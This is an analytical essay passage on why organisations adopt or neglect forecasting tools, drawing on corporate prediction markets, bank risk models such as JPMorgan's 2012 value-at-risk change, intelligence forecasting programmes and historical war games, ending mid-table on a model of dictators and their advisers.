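Needing advice didn't make people more likely to seek it in any of these trials. German investors who needed it more were more likely to refuse it, while need made almost no difference among Kenyan entrepreneurs. The contrast may be due to the effort of getting advice, since the Kenyans could ask a question in an app they probably used every day, and the researchers kept reminding them to do so. They had also completed three surveys before the trial began, which would have screened out the least diligent. If the effort kept the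 worst investors away, AI advisors built into everyday software could reach many people who would never have made an appointment with a human advisor.

That would help them only if the advice were reliable. In the two brokerages, where the advice was mostly reliable, the least skilled investors had the most to gain from following it. In Kenya, where businesses received a mix of good and bad suggestions, the weaker ones lost money. AI forecasts of what would happen if an organisation went ahead with a one-off project are probably closer to the Kenyan case, because users can't easily tell which forecasts to trust.

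Habit matters a great deal in the American cities, and it could favour cautious organisations. A company that already holds a safety review before every launch can add a forecast of accidents to that review, and already has somebody whose job is to read it. A company without such a review would have to create one. But it may well hold a weekly meeting about its competitors, where a forecast of their next product would fit just as easily. Habit would then lead the first company to use AI forecasts to decide whether to launch, and the second to use them only to launch sooner.

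None of the researchers measured caution in the sense of concern about harm to others. Otis and colleagues recorded how conscientious each entrepreneur was, but the comparisons they planned in advance were by past performance, gender and use of ChatGPT.

Low skill is a poor measure of recklessness, since experienced drivers can be reckless and learners are often very careful. The German investor who turns down good advice risks mainly his own savings, and the Kenyan shopkeeper who cuts her prices too far is trying to follow instructions. These trials give some support to Leong's expectation that unwise people will get less from AI advice, at least when its quality is mixed. They don't support his expectation that irresponsible people will also get less from it, because an irresponsible company may employ excellent managers. If the Kenyan result carries over, those managers would be good at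 picking suggestions that make the company money, including ones that put other people at risk.

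## How firms have used prediction markets and risk models

Some companies have tried forecasting tools whose results could embarrass their own managers. One is the internal prediction market, in which employees bet on questions about the business, such as whether a product will launch on time. *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007) describes a market that Microsoft researcher Todd Proebsting set up in 2004 for a manager who wanted to know when a team would finish software due that November. Proebsting gave each trader $50 and offered six bets on completion dates, ranging from before November to after February.

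Suppose a contract pays $10 if a software product ships in November and nothing otherwise. If employees are trading it at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance. A tester who knows about serious bugs might put the chance at only 10%. The contract is then worth $1 to her, so she expects to gain $2.20 on each one she sells. Her sales push the price down, and the manager learns from the lower price that a November release is less likely, which the tester might never have said in a meeting.

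### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied three of the largest prediction markets run by companies. One belonged to Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and other materials. In the version they published in an economics journal, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) call the company only "Firm X". Cowgill had helped create Google's market while he worked there.

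| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005–2007 | May–December 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 hand-picked employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | The company's quarterly goals | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Commodity prices, the economy, politics |
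| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Recognition |
| Reduction in mean squared error, compared with experts | 27% | 26% (car sales) | 8–9% |

Mean squared error squares each miss before averaging, so large misses count for more. A 26% reduction means the typical miss shrank by about 14%. If Ford's official forecaster was usually off by 1,000 vehicles, the market would have been off by about 860.

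Ford's market was compared with the strongest benchmark, because the company plans its purchases and production around the official forecast. But the comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The results at Google and Koch have much stronger statistical support, but those markets were compared only with estimates that experts made when they helped to design the contracts. The experts may have put less work into those estimates than Ford put into its forecast.

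*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that employees trading in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether colleagues would finish projects on schedule. They overpriced contracts on punctual completion by about 24 percentage points, after adjusting for other biases. People working on a project, and their friends, were particularly likely to bet on its success, perhaps because they believed in it or wanted management to. But they made only about a tenth of the trades, and other well-informed employees bet against them. Optimism was also greater among new recruits and on days when Google's shares rose.

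By the end of the period, these biases had largely disappeared. Experienced traders made money by correcting them, and unsuccessful traders tended to stop trading. Ford's market on new features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, was much less accurate and greatly overestimated the appeal of features that employees felt lukewarm about, but the data cover only its first 15 days. Koch's market had almost no bias from the start.

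At least one forecast changed a decision. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily against it succeeding. After another executive joked about the bets at a company meeting, management changed its plans for the new team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post the next quarter. The executives listened to bad news, but they only had to change how they pursued their goal, not give it up.

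Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to measure such effects by randomly choosing which goals had a market, but Google had too few suitable goals for them to detect any plausible effect.

### Why companies dropped them

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) reported these results with approval. According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Robin Hanson commented that whether the markets had worked depends on what "worked" means, because the companies had discontinued them. Hanson is a pioneer of prediction markets and has spent decades trying to get organisations to use them.

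Google's first prediction market closed after its creators failed in their main goal of turning it into a public product, and unwelcome forecasts had little to do with it, according to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. About 20% of employees bet on the market over three years. American gambling laws prevented a public version, so its creators lobbied regulators for an exemption. After the 2008 financial crisis, Washington lost interest in loosening financial rules, engineers left the project, and the last bets were settled in 2011.

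Dan Schwarz launched a second prediction market at Google in 2020, and about 15,000 people had used it by late 2022. Most managers supported it, but few would spend money on it. The people who forecast Google's need for data centres mostly accepted that the market would make their forecasts more accurate, but they cared more about whether the hundreds of people who used the forecasts could understand and adjust them.

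The market sometimes covered the wrong questions. In 2022, Schwarz ran a contest on large language models, with questions such as whether Google would add them to Gmail by the following spring. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he realised that executives would rather have known what Microsoft and OpenAI were about to do.

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, add that a market can cost more than its forecasts are worth. Even if a market made a company's decisions 20% better, managers might not notice and might drop it after a trial. The magazine *Asterisk* also points out that the trials at companies and intelligence agencies were all small, and markets become more accurate with more bettors. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies fail to adopt these markets than about why.

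In *Heads In The Sand*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson offers a less charitable explanation, arguing that many managers don't want accurate forecasts because they would then have to answer for the results. When a project fails, its manager can usually claim that nobody could have foreseen it, but that claim is hard to make if there is a public record of employees betting on failure.

*Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) gives this some support. Henry Berg, who worked on the company's markets, found those on project schedules "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so", though he had too little data to score them properly. Some of them undermined managers, and in one extreme case somebody shut the market down early. None of the early groups made the markets part of their normal business. Berg also describes a more ordinary problem: people aren't interested in a forecast when a project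 is on time, and are too busy to use one when it is late.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects became a famous debacle, which they say they cannot name. The managers may not have wanted a clear measure of their performance, or they may have already known about the problems and wanted to protect morale. They may also have had legal reasons. A forecast that an important project will fail can count as inside information, and the company must then either disclose it or stop employees from trading on it.

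Fortune (2010) describes a trial that Crowdcast, a start-up that ran prediction markets, held at a company that makes a household lubricant. The market beat the company's official forecast on every measure, including sales and new customers. But the head of sales, who had been there for 20 years, ignored the results, and Crowdcast didn't win the contract. This is Crowdcast's account, and the head of sales may have had reasons that Crowdcast never heard.

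These cases can't show how often firms close markets because of bad news, since nobody has a reason to close a market that forecasts success. Researchers would need to compare how many markets survive after good and bad forecasts. Hanson (2007) suggested a similar test in *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*. He listed eight possible reasons for companies' lack of interest, from wasted time to managers' wish to fudge the figures, and proposed checking the predictions of each against actual cases.

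Without such a test, we can't rule out indifference, which probably also explains why the cities DellaVigna and colleagues studied dropped most of their successful letters. Hanson has sounded less certain at times. GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) records that he found it unclear why organisations are reluctant. In a more recent interview, the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he blames the generally slow pace of innovation, which he thinks slows further when a new idea threatens the people in charge.

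### Forecasts about oneself and about rivals

Schwarz's experience suggests that companies find it much easier to forecast their competitors' next moves than their own progress, because forecasting their own progress means sharing sensitive data and risking embarrassment for their managers. If he is right, a company in a race will most readily adopt the forecasts that help it race. His contest did not test this, because its questions were mainly about Google.

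A company with good reason to worry about hurting people can also reject forecasts. Before starting his second market at Google, Schwarz worked at Waymo, which makes self-driving cars. He asked engineers to predict measures of safety, hoping to learn which projects would do most to prevent collisions. One vice-president objected that the forecasts would help the company's divisions share this information, which his own division was trying to restrict. Schwarz found no manager willing to support the market.

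AI forecasters could help show whether cost and thin trading are the main reasons managers avoid forecasts about their own projects. Schwarz, who now runs FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, expects AI to make them cheaper. An AI forecaster also doesn't need a crowd of traders. If managers still avoid these forecasts when each one costs a few dollars, the main reasons must lie elsewhere.

### Banks with strong and weak risk managers

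Corporate prediction markets reveal little about recklessness, because a late product seldom hurts outsiders. Banks are a better test, because outsiders can bear part of their losses and because banks' accounts and share prices give a regular measure of the risks they take. Banks also share a standard decision aid, value at risk (VaR), which is an estimate of the loss that a bank will exceed only rarely over a given period. A trading desk with a one-day VaR of $100m at the 99% level should lose more than $100m on about one trading day in a hundred.

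Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks benefit from having people with the power to act on such figures. They scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was senior and was well paid relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

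The banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it, and their shares fell less on the worst days. But this could be a selection effect. Cautious directors might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well even without the officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and compared each bank with itself over time. After a bank's score for risk controls rose, its shares tended to have smaller extreme losses than before. Lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious culture, can't explain that change. The researchers also used a statistical method that accounts for banks changing their controls in response to past risks. Neither step rules out the possibility that a new chief executive strengthened the controls and cut risk at the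 same time, so the evidence that stronger controls reduce risk is good but not conclusive.

Large banks with weak risk managers also had risk models, so having the models can't explain much of the difference between these banks and those with strong risk managers. A more likely explanation is that a trader could overrule or ignore a junior risk officer but had to listen to one who was among the bank's top executives.

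### When understating risk saves capital

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could ask to use its own models to estimate that risk. For example, if the standard rules give a €100m loan a risk weight of 100% and banks must hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount, the loan requires €8m of capital. If the bank's model lowers the weight to 60%, the loan requires only €4.8m.

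Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that German banks understated risk under this system, and did so more when they had more to gain. The banks had moved to the system one group of loans at a time, so the researchers could compare loans assessed by a bank's own model with loans the same bank still assessed by the standard rules. In a 2016 draft, they reported that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans assessed by the models defaulted more often than the others, even though the banks held less capital against them.

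The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. If so, they used a realistic estimate of the risk to set the price, where a mistake would cost them money, and reported a lower one to regulators.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found something similar in banks' trading. Under the rules at the time, a bank had to hold capital for trading risk equal to roughly three times its reported VaR. If its losses exceeded the reported figure too often, regulators raised the multiple, up to a maximum of four.

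This penalty could be too small to deter a bank from under-reporting its risk. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100m, so an honest report would require $300m of capital. If it reports $70m, it needs only $210m at first. Assuming its losses follow a normal distribution, they will exceed the reported figure on about 13 days a year instead of two or three, and regulators will raise the multiple to four. But the bank will then need $280m, which is still less than the $300m an honest report would require. Regulators could also order the bank to fix its model, but a bank that is short of capital may care only about the next few months.

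Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk (VaR) more often in the following quarter. The pattern was strongest when the financial system was under stress. Market turmoil could explain part of it, because turmoil reduces banks' capital and also causes losses that exceed even an honestly calculated VaR. But the researchers found further evidence of understatement at a point in the rules where the expected benefit of understating risk changes abruptly.

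A bank that has lost most of its capital is close to being a reckless actor. Its shareholders keep the profits if a gamble succeeds but have little left to lose if it fails, so others bear much of the loss. The figures these banks reported became the least reliable.

### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan did much to popularise VaR in the 1990s. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, lost billions of dollars on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) traced what happened to the office's VaR in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*:

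| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Limit | The office's VaR could not exceed $95m, and the whole bank's could not exceed $125m |
| Breach | In mid-January 2012, the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over the wider one for four days |
| Response | Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140m |
| New model | At the end of January, a new model cut the office's VaR for 27 January from $132m to $66m |
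| Reported figure | In April, the bank reported an average of $67m for the first quarter. In May, it went back to the old model and corrected this to $129m |
| Loss | At least $6.2bn over the year |

The new model halved the figure without reducing the risk. An analyst in the investment office had developed the model, which relied on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand and that contained formula errors. The lower figure put the office back under its limit, so it could buy more. The net size of its credit portfolio grew from $51bn at the end of 2011 to $157bn three months later.

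VaR covers a single day, so it can't be compared directly with a loss that built up over months. But on one day in April, the office lost about $400m, six times the new model's January figure and three times the old model's. The portfolio had grown since January, and VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst days will be, so the old model would not have predicted the loss either. Still, if the bank had kept the old model, the office would have stayed over its limit, and someone senior would have had to make it sell or openly approve a higher limit.

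In February, another of the bank's measures produced a much more alarming figure, a possible loss of $6.3bn over a very bad year. A senior risk manager in the office wrote that these numbers looked "like garbage". The measure described an extreme case, so its closeness to the final loss is partly luck. Still, the office disputed this unwelcome figure but adopted the faulty tool that produced a convenient one.

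This could have happened without anyone planting the errors. People who want a lower risk figure have little reason to look for mistakes in the model that produces it. Other banks may have lowered their risk figures with equally poor models and avoided a Senate investigation because they were lucky.

### Who controls the model

JPMorgan already required an independent group to review new models, and that group approved this one despite the spreadsheets. The bank's main regulator received reports that included both the breach and the new model but didn't follow them up. German banks also needed their supervisors' permission to use their own models. Advance approval therefore did little to stop JPMorgan or the German banks from understating their risks.

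Controls worked better at Google, where project members could bet on their own success but other employees could win prizes by betting against them. At JPMorgan, employees outside the investment office had no comparable way to push its value-at-risk (VaR) estimate back up. Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that a senior risk officer can also act as a check, as long as the traders don't control the officer's career.

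Regulators can also limit how much a bank gains from a model that understates risk, without making the model itself more accurate. In 2017, the international committee behind the Basel rules agreed on a floor: a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. If the €100m loan were the bank's only one, the bank would need at least €5.8m of capital, however safe the model made the loan look.

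Firms don't need outside control when they bear the losses from their own mistakes. Koch used its market to forecast things like commodity prices, which affect its profits but are a poor measure of any manager's performance. The market had the least bias of the three and was still running after almost five years. German banks also seem to have estimated risk realistically when they set interest rates. A reckless company will therefore probably use forecasts well when its own profits depend on them, but distort them when they measure the danger to everyone else.

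An AI forecaster would make this kind of distortion easier. JPMorgan's investment office had to build a new model and get it approved, while a company that runs its own AI forecaster could reword the question or switch to another system until the estimated accident risk falls below its limit. To prevent this, someone outside the project would have to choose the question and the system in advance and keep a record of every answer.

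## How governments have used forecasts, war games and intelligence

At JPMorgan, the people taking the risks also controlled the model that measured them. Most governments try to avoid this by separating the officials who forecast from the leaders who decide, so that an analyst can, in principle, tell a president that a war will go badly. Governments also declassify some records, which can show who wanted a forecast, what the forecasters concluded and what the leader then did.

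### A forecasting tournament and a classified market

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, held a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) from 2011 to 2015. Research teams gathered probabilities from thousands of amateurs on about 500 questions, such as whether Syria's President Assad would still be in power at the end of the following year. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, attribute its success to training forecasters to use base rates and resist common biases, having them work in teams, and giving more weight to its superforecasters.

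Tetlock said in the talk *Superforecasting* (2015) that senior intelligence officials opposed the project and younger staff pushed it through. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior analyst at the CIA and the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times (2012) that he didn't believe in the wisdom of crowds and that wisdom came from experts.

*Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts* (Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, 2022) traces the often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat analysts with access to secrets by 30% to a comparison with the intelligence agencies' own prediction market. It attributes part of the gap to the Good Judgment Project's better way of combining forecasts. The amateur forecasters still did remarkably well, but the figure doesn't show that they knew more than the analysts.

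The agencies' market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, opened in 2010 on a classified network. It worked like the corporate markets in the previous section, except that analysts traded in points, which avoided conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its life. None of the interviewees knew of an attempt to put the tournament's forecasts into a finished report.

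Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) found the US intelligence community's prediction market more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Such reports seldom give numerical probabilities, so Stastny and Lehner had other analysts infer them from the text. A report could therefore score badly because these analysts misunderstood it. In a reply to the study, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel (2019) concludes that the question is still open. If he is right, the agencies may have neglected a tool that was only as accurate as their existing reports.

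No agency wanted to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, took it over for a time, then returned it to IARPA. IARPA decided that operating a finished system was outside its research mission, and funding ran out in 2020.

That April, the British government launched a similar programme called Cosmic Bazaar. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast such things as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, and the site ranked them by accuracy. In its first year, 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts, though only about 200 took part regularly each month. INFER (2023), an American public forecasting programme, put the total at 2,000 forecasters when the two programmes began asking their users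 the same set of questions. Those questions closed in January 2024, and there seems to be little public information about Cosmic Bazaar since then.

INFER grew out of Foretell, a Georgetown University project, and later moved to the research organisation RAND. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), RAND relaunched it in September 2024 and wanted it to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on American policy questions. RAND still listed the programme in March 2026, in *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, but has since closed it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is now a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people.

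### Why the forecasts had so little influence

Michael Horowitz and colleagues argued in *Keeping Score* (2021), a white paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that governments should make and score forecasts routinely. Samotin and colleagues draw on it for one of the explanations they tested, that officials gain nothing professionally by using these tools. They interviewed 25 people who knew the American programmes, from regional analysts to a national security adviser, and sorted their answers by the obstacles they mentioned:

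| Obstacle | Interviewees who mentioned it | What they typically described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | No office had the job of using the forecasts, and analysts had no incentive to |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers did not find probabilities useful |
| Doubts about accuracy | 12 (48%) | People did not know the tools' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Analysts had no time to learn a new system |
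| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People distrusted unfamiliar methods |

The researchers mainly asked how to make future programmes permanent, which is slightly different from asking why the earlier ones failed. An official who answers "find a senior sponsor" may be recommending what usually works in a bureaucracy. Still, the lack of a sponsor fits the market's history, and it resembles what happened in the American cities that tested a better letter and then did not send it.

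Some of the obstacles would remain even if someone took responsibility. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials feared a record of their mistakes, much as Hanson says managers do. Another pointed out that the market gave every analyst's opinion equal weight, regardless of rank. These people were cautious about their careers, whereas someone worried about harm to others would presumably want to know if the agency's estimates were wrong.

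Decision-makers may have had a better reason to ignore the forecasts. One interviewee argued that few major foreign policy choices depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. If so, a more accurate forecast would seldom help a minister much. But Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which small differences in probability did affect national security professionals' decisions.

The questions were also part of the problem. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the administration that took office in 2025, Turan, Hickman and Barrett explain that IARPA wanted to know how accurate crowds were, so it chose questions that were easy to write and settle but less relevant to policy. The three want officials to help write the questions, though they also blame internal politics for much of the failure. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in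 *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, present forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods rather than a replacement, which may make it less threatening.

Sixty percent of the interviewees favored requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them. One interviewee thought this would stop officials from picking out convenient findings as a report moved up the chain of command. Others expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality.

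Public prediction markets now provide some of this information to anyone, including officials. In January 2026, traders put the chance of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, being out of power by the end of the month at 20%. Scott Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday* that he had once expected such markets to revolutionise society, but that they did not seem to have done so. He suggested that a few officials might be benefiting slightly without anyone noticing. CNA's *The odds racket in prediction markets* reports that a similar market, with a deadline of 31 March, stood at 27% hours before an American and Israeli operation killed Khamenei on 28 February. It warns intelligence agencies against trusting markets that reduce a complicated situation to one number.

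These programmes suggest that prudent institutions don't always seek out good decision aids. Intelligence agencies exist partly to prevent nasty surprises, yet they hardly used a tool that was at least competitive with their own reports. Few people looked at the forecasts for long, so bad news doesn't explain why the agencies neglected them.

### The SIGMA war games

In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were debating whether to bomb North Vietnam, which supported the communist insurgency in South Vietnam. Some expected gradually heavier bombing to persuade the government in Hanoi to end that support. The war-gaming agency of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, explored this kind of escalation in two games, SIGMA I-64 in April and SIGMA II-64 in September.

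A Blue team represented the United States, and opposing players represented North Vietnam and its allies. Each side decided on its moves, and a control team judged the results and described the situation for the next round. The players in September included McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force. The scenario tool that Forethought proposes would work similarly, with AI models in place of the officials.

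The bombing did not work in either game. As H. R. McMaster recounts in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), the players representing Hanoi responded by stepping up the war in the South, and the American players were soon heading towards a much larger commitment. An intelligence panel came to a similar view that November, according to the *Pentagon Papers*, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. It thought Hanoi would probably accept some damage in a test of wills, and that attacks on North Vietnam's small industrial sector would not be decisive.

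The United States began sustained bombing and landed its first combat troops in March 1965. By the end of the year it had about 184,000 troops in South Vietnam.

There is little sign that the games' results reached Johnson in any detail or that he asked for them. But Bundy had played in one. In a February 1965 memo to Johnson, he recommended the bombing and put its chance of success between 25% and 75%. He added that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it", partly because nobody could then accuse the United States of not doing all it could.

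Bundy had therefore considered the risk of failure. He recommended bombing at every probability in his range, so a forecast of 30% would not have changed his recommendation. The interviewee made the same point about 20% and 40% in a much less serious case. An accurate forecast could have changed the decision only if it had persuaded Bundy that a failed bombing campaign would leave the United States worse off than not bombing. The war games did suggest this, because in them the failed bombing led to a bigger war.

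LeMay drew a different lesson. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), he complained during the game that the American side was sparing the targets that mattered. On this view, the game was evidence against gradual bombing but not against heavy bombing. People can disagree in this way because a war game's outcome depends on the control team's judgement, and someone who dislikes the result can blame the rules.

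### Johnson's change of course in 1968

Three years later Johnson did accept unwelcome analysis about the same war. After communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968, the American military soon asked for about 206,000 more troops. Johnson had his new defence secretary, Clark Clifford, review the request. Clifford later wrote that he asked the generals how long the war would last with the extra troops and how they planned to win it, and that their answers turned him against sending the troops.

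Johnson also consulted a group of former officials and generals known as the Wise Men. In November 1967 they encouraged him to persevere. In late March 1968 they heard briefings from the State Department, the military and the CIA, and most of them then told him that the United States should begin to disengage. Johnson was angry and wanted to hear what the briefers had told them. On 31 March he announced that he would stop bombing most of North Vietnam, seek talks and not run for re-election.

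The analysis was only one of several pressures on Johnson. He had done badly in the New Hampshire primary earlier that month, public support for the war was falling, and its cost was contributing to a dollar crisis. His change was also limited, since more than half of the Americans who died in the war were killed after that speech. But he turned down most of the generals' request and reversed a policy he had publicly committed to, after people he had chosen told him it was failing.

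The circumstances differed from 1964 in ways that could matter for any decision aid. Johnson asked for the advice himself. It came from people who had supported the war, so he could not easily dismiss them as opponents. He also had three years of results to compare with the optimistic forecasts. An organisation that waits for such results before it listens will learn too late about a project whose first failure would be final.

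### RYaN and the reports that officers had to send

By 1981, Soviet leaders badly wanted to be warned of any attack. Stalin had dismissed many reports in 1941 that Germany was about to invade, and Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, now feared that the United States might be planning a surprise nuclear attack. That year the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide operation to detect preparations for one. It was known as RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack.

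*Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991), by the historian Christopher Andrew and Oleg Gordievsky, contains orders that Moscow sent to KGB stations abroad. Gordievsky had been a KGB officer in London while secretly working for British intelligence. Moscow told officers to watch for signs of an attack, such as unusual late-night activity at government buildings and changes in the collection of donated blood. Gordievsky says his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Their reports seemed to confirm Moscow's fears, and Moscow then asked for more.

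Some invented figures show how this can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose the lights at a defence ministry stay on late on 60% of nights before an attack and 50% of other nights. Seeing the lights on then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and seeing them off multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. An analyst in Moscow starts by putting the probability of an attack at 0.1%.

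If officers watch for 20 nights and report all of them, ten with the lights on and ten with the lights off, the probability falls slightly, to about 0.07%. If they watch for 40 nights but report only the 20 when the lights were on, and the analyst assumes the record is complete, the probability rises to 3.7%, even though every report is true and the arithmetic is correct.

The KGB also had a computer model that used about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a secret 1990 report, declassified in 2015. The KGB considered 60% to 70% a safe margin, but by 1984 the figure had fallen to 45%. Below 40%, the KGB and the military would have had to tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. One source told the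 Americans that a pre-emptive Soviet strike might then have followed within weeks.

In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert but did not attack. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed the danger had been serious. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the danger was much exaggerated and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during the exercise.

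The people in charge of RYaN wanted the tool, paid for it and took its results seriously, mainly to avoid being attacked, unlike the leaders in the usual story, who ignore their advisers. Despite Blackwell's result, the extra information could harm them, because they apparently did not know how strongly their own orders affected the reports. A modern AI system that summarised the same reports would have the same weakness unless it accounted for what the officers had left out.

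### Two sets of forecasts before the Iraq war

American agencies produced two kinds of assessment before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. One concerned Iraq's weapons, and the other what would happen after the United States removed Saddam Hussein. Because the same agencies wrote both for the same administration within a few months, the comparison is unusually informative:

| | Weapons estimate, October 2002 | Post-war assessments, January 2003 |
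|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | Senators, before a vote on the use of force | The intelligence agencies themselves |
| Main conclusions | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Building a democracy would be long and difficult, rival groups might fight one another, and al-Qaeda might exploit the situation |
| What happened | Inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme | Iraq suffered an insurgency and a civil war |
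| How the administration used it | As a central part of its public case for war | With little visible effect on its plans |

The administration relied on the inaccurate forecast and neglected the largely accurate one. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which published the post-war assessments in 2007, found that they had gone to senior officials at the White House and the Pentagon, so lack of access does not explain the neglect.

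Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' work on the region, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He wrote that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. If he is right, the administration's use of intelligence was tactical. However, Pillar was defending his own profession, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" on almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgements.

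Both accounts can be true. Analysts had assumed for years that Saddam was hiding weapons, and they read ambiguous evidence as support for that assumption. The administration had little reason to question a conclusion that supported its policy, just as JPMorgan's investment office had little reason to question its new model. But the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. The full estimate included these dissents, but readers had to look for them.

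The military had also studied the problems that might follow Saddam's fall, in a 1999 exercise called Desert Crossing held by General Anthony Zinni, then the American commander for the Middle East. Planners assumed about 400,000 troops, more than twice as many as the United States used to occupy Iraq, and participants still expected serious instability. Zinni later said that when he reminded his old headquarters of the exercise before the invasion, people there had never heard of it. A military headquarters, like the American cities, may lose what it has learned when the people involved leave.

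### Why a ruler may choose a worse adviser

Saddam Hussein got worse advice than his enemies did. *Saddam's Delusions* (Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, 2006), based on captured documents and interviews with his former officials, found that officers told him what he wanted to hear about his army's strength. In 1982, during the war with Iran, he asked his ministers for candid advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down temporarily. Saddam had him killed, and few people offered candid advice after that.

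Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why a rational dictator might want incompetent subordinates even if he values good information. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A dictator needs a close subordinate, the vizier, to judge how dangerous his enemies are.
2. An enemy can offer the vizier a reward for switching sides.
3. Switching pays if the enemy wins, but the dictator will punish the vizier if the enemy loses.
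4. A competent vizier can tell strong enemies from weak ones, and so knows when it is safe to switch.
5. An incompetent vizier can't tell, so switching is a gamble and loyalty is the better choice.
6. The dictator therefore gives up some competence to get loyalty, and gives up more of it when he is weak.

Suppose that 30% of plots are strong enough to succeed and that, compared with staying loyal, a vizier gains 5 by joining a successful plot and loses 10 by joining a failed one. Joining is then worthwhile only if the plot has at least a two-thirds chance of success.

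| How often the vizier judges a plot correctly | Chance that a plot he thinks is strong will succeed | Expected gain from joining it | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 30% | −5.5 | Stays loyal |
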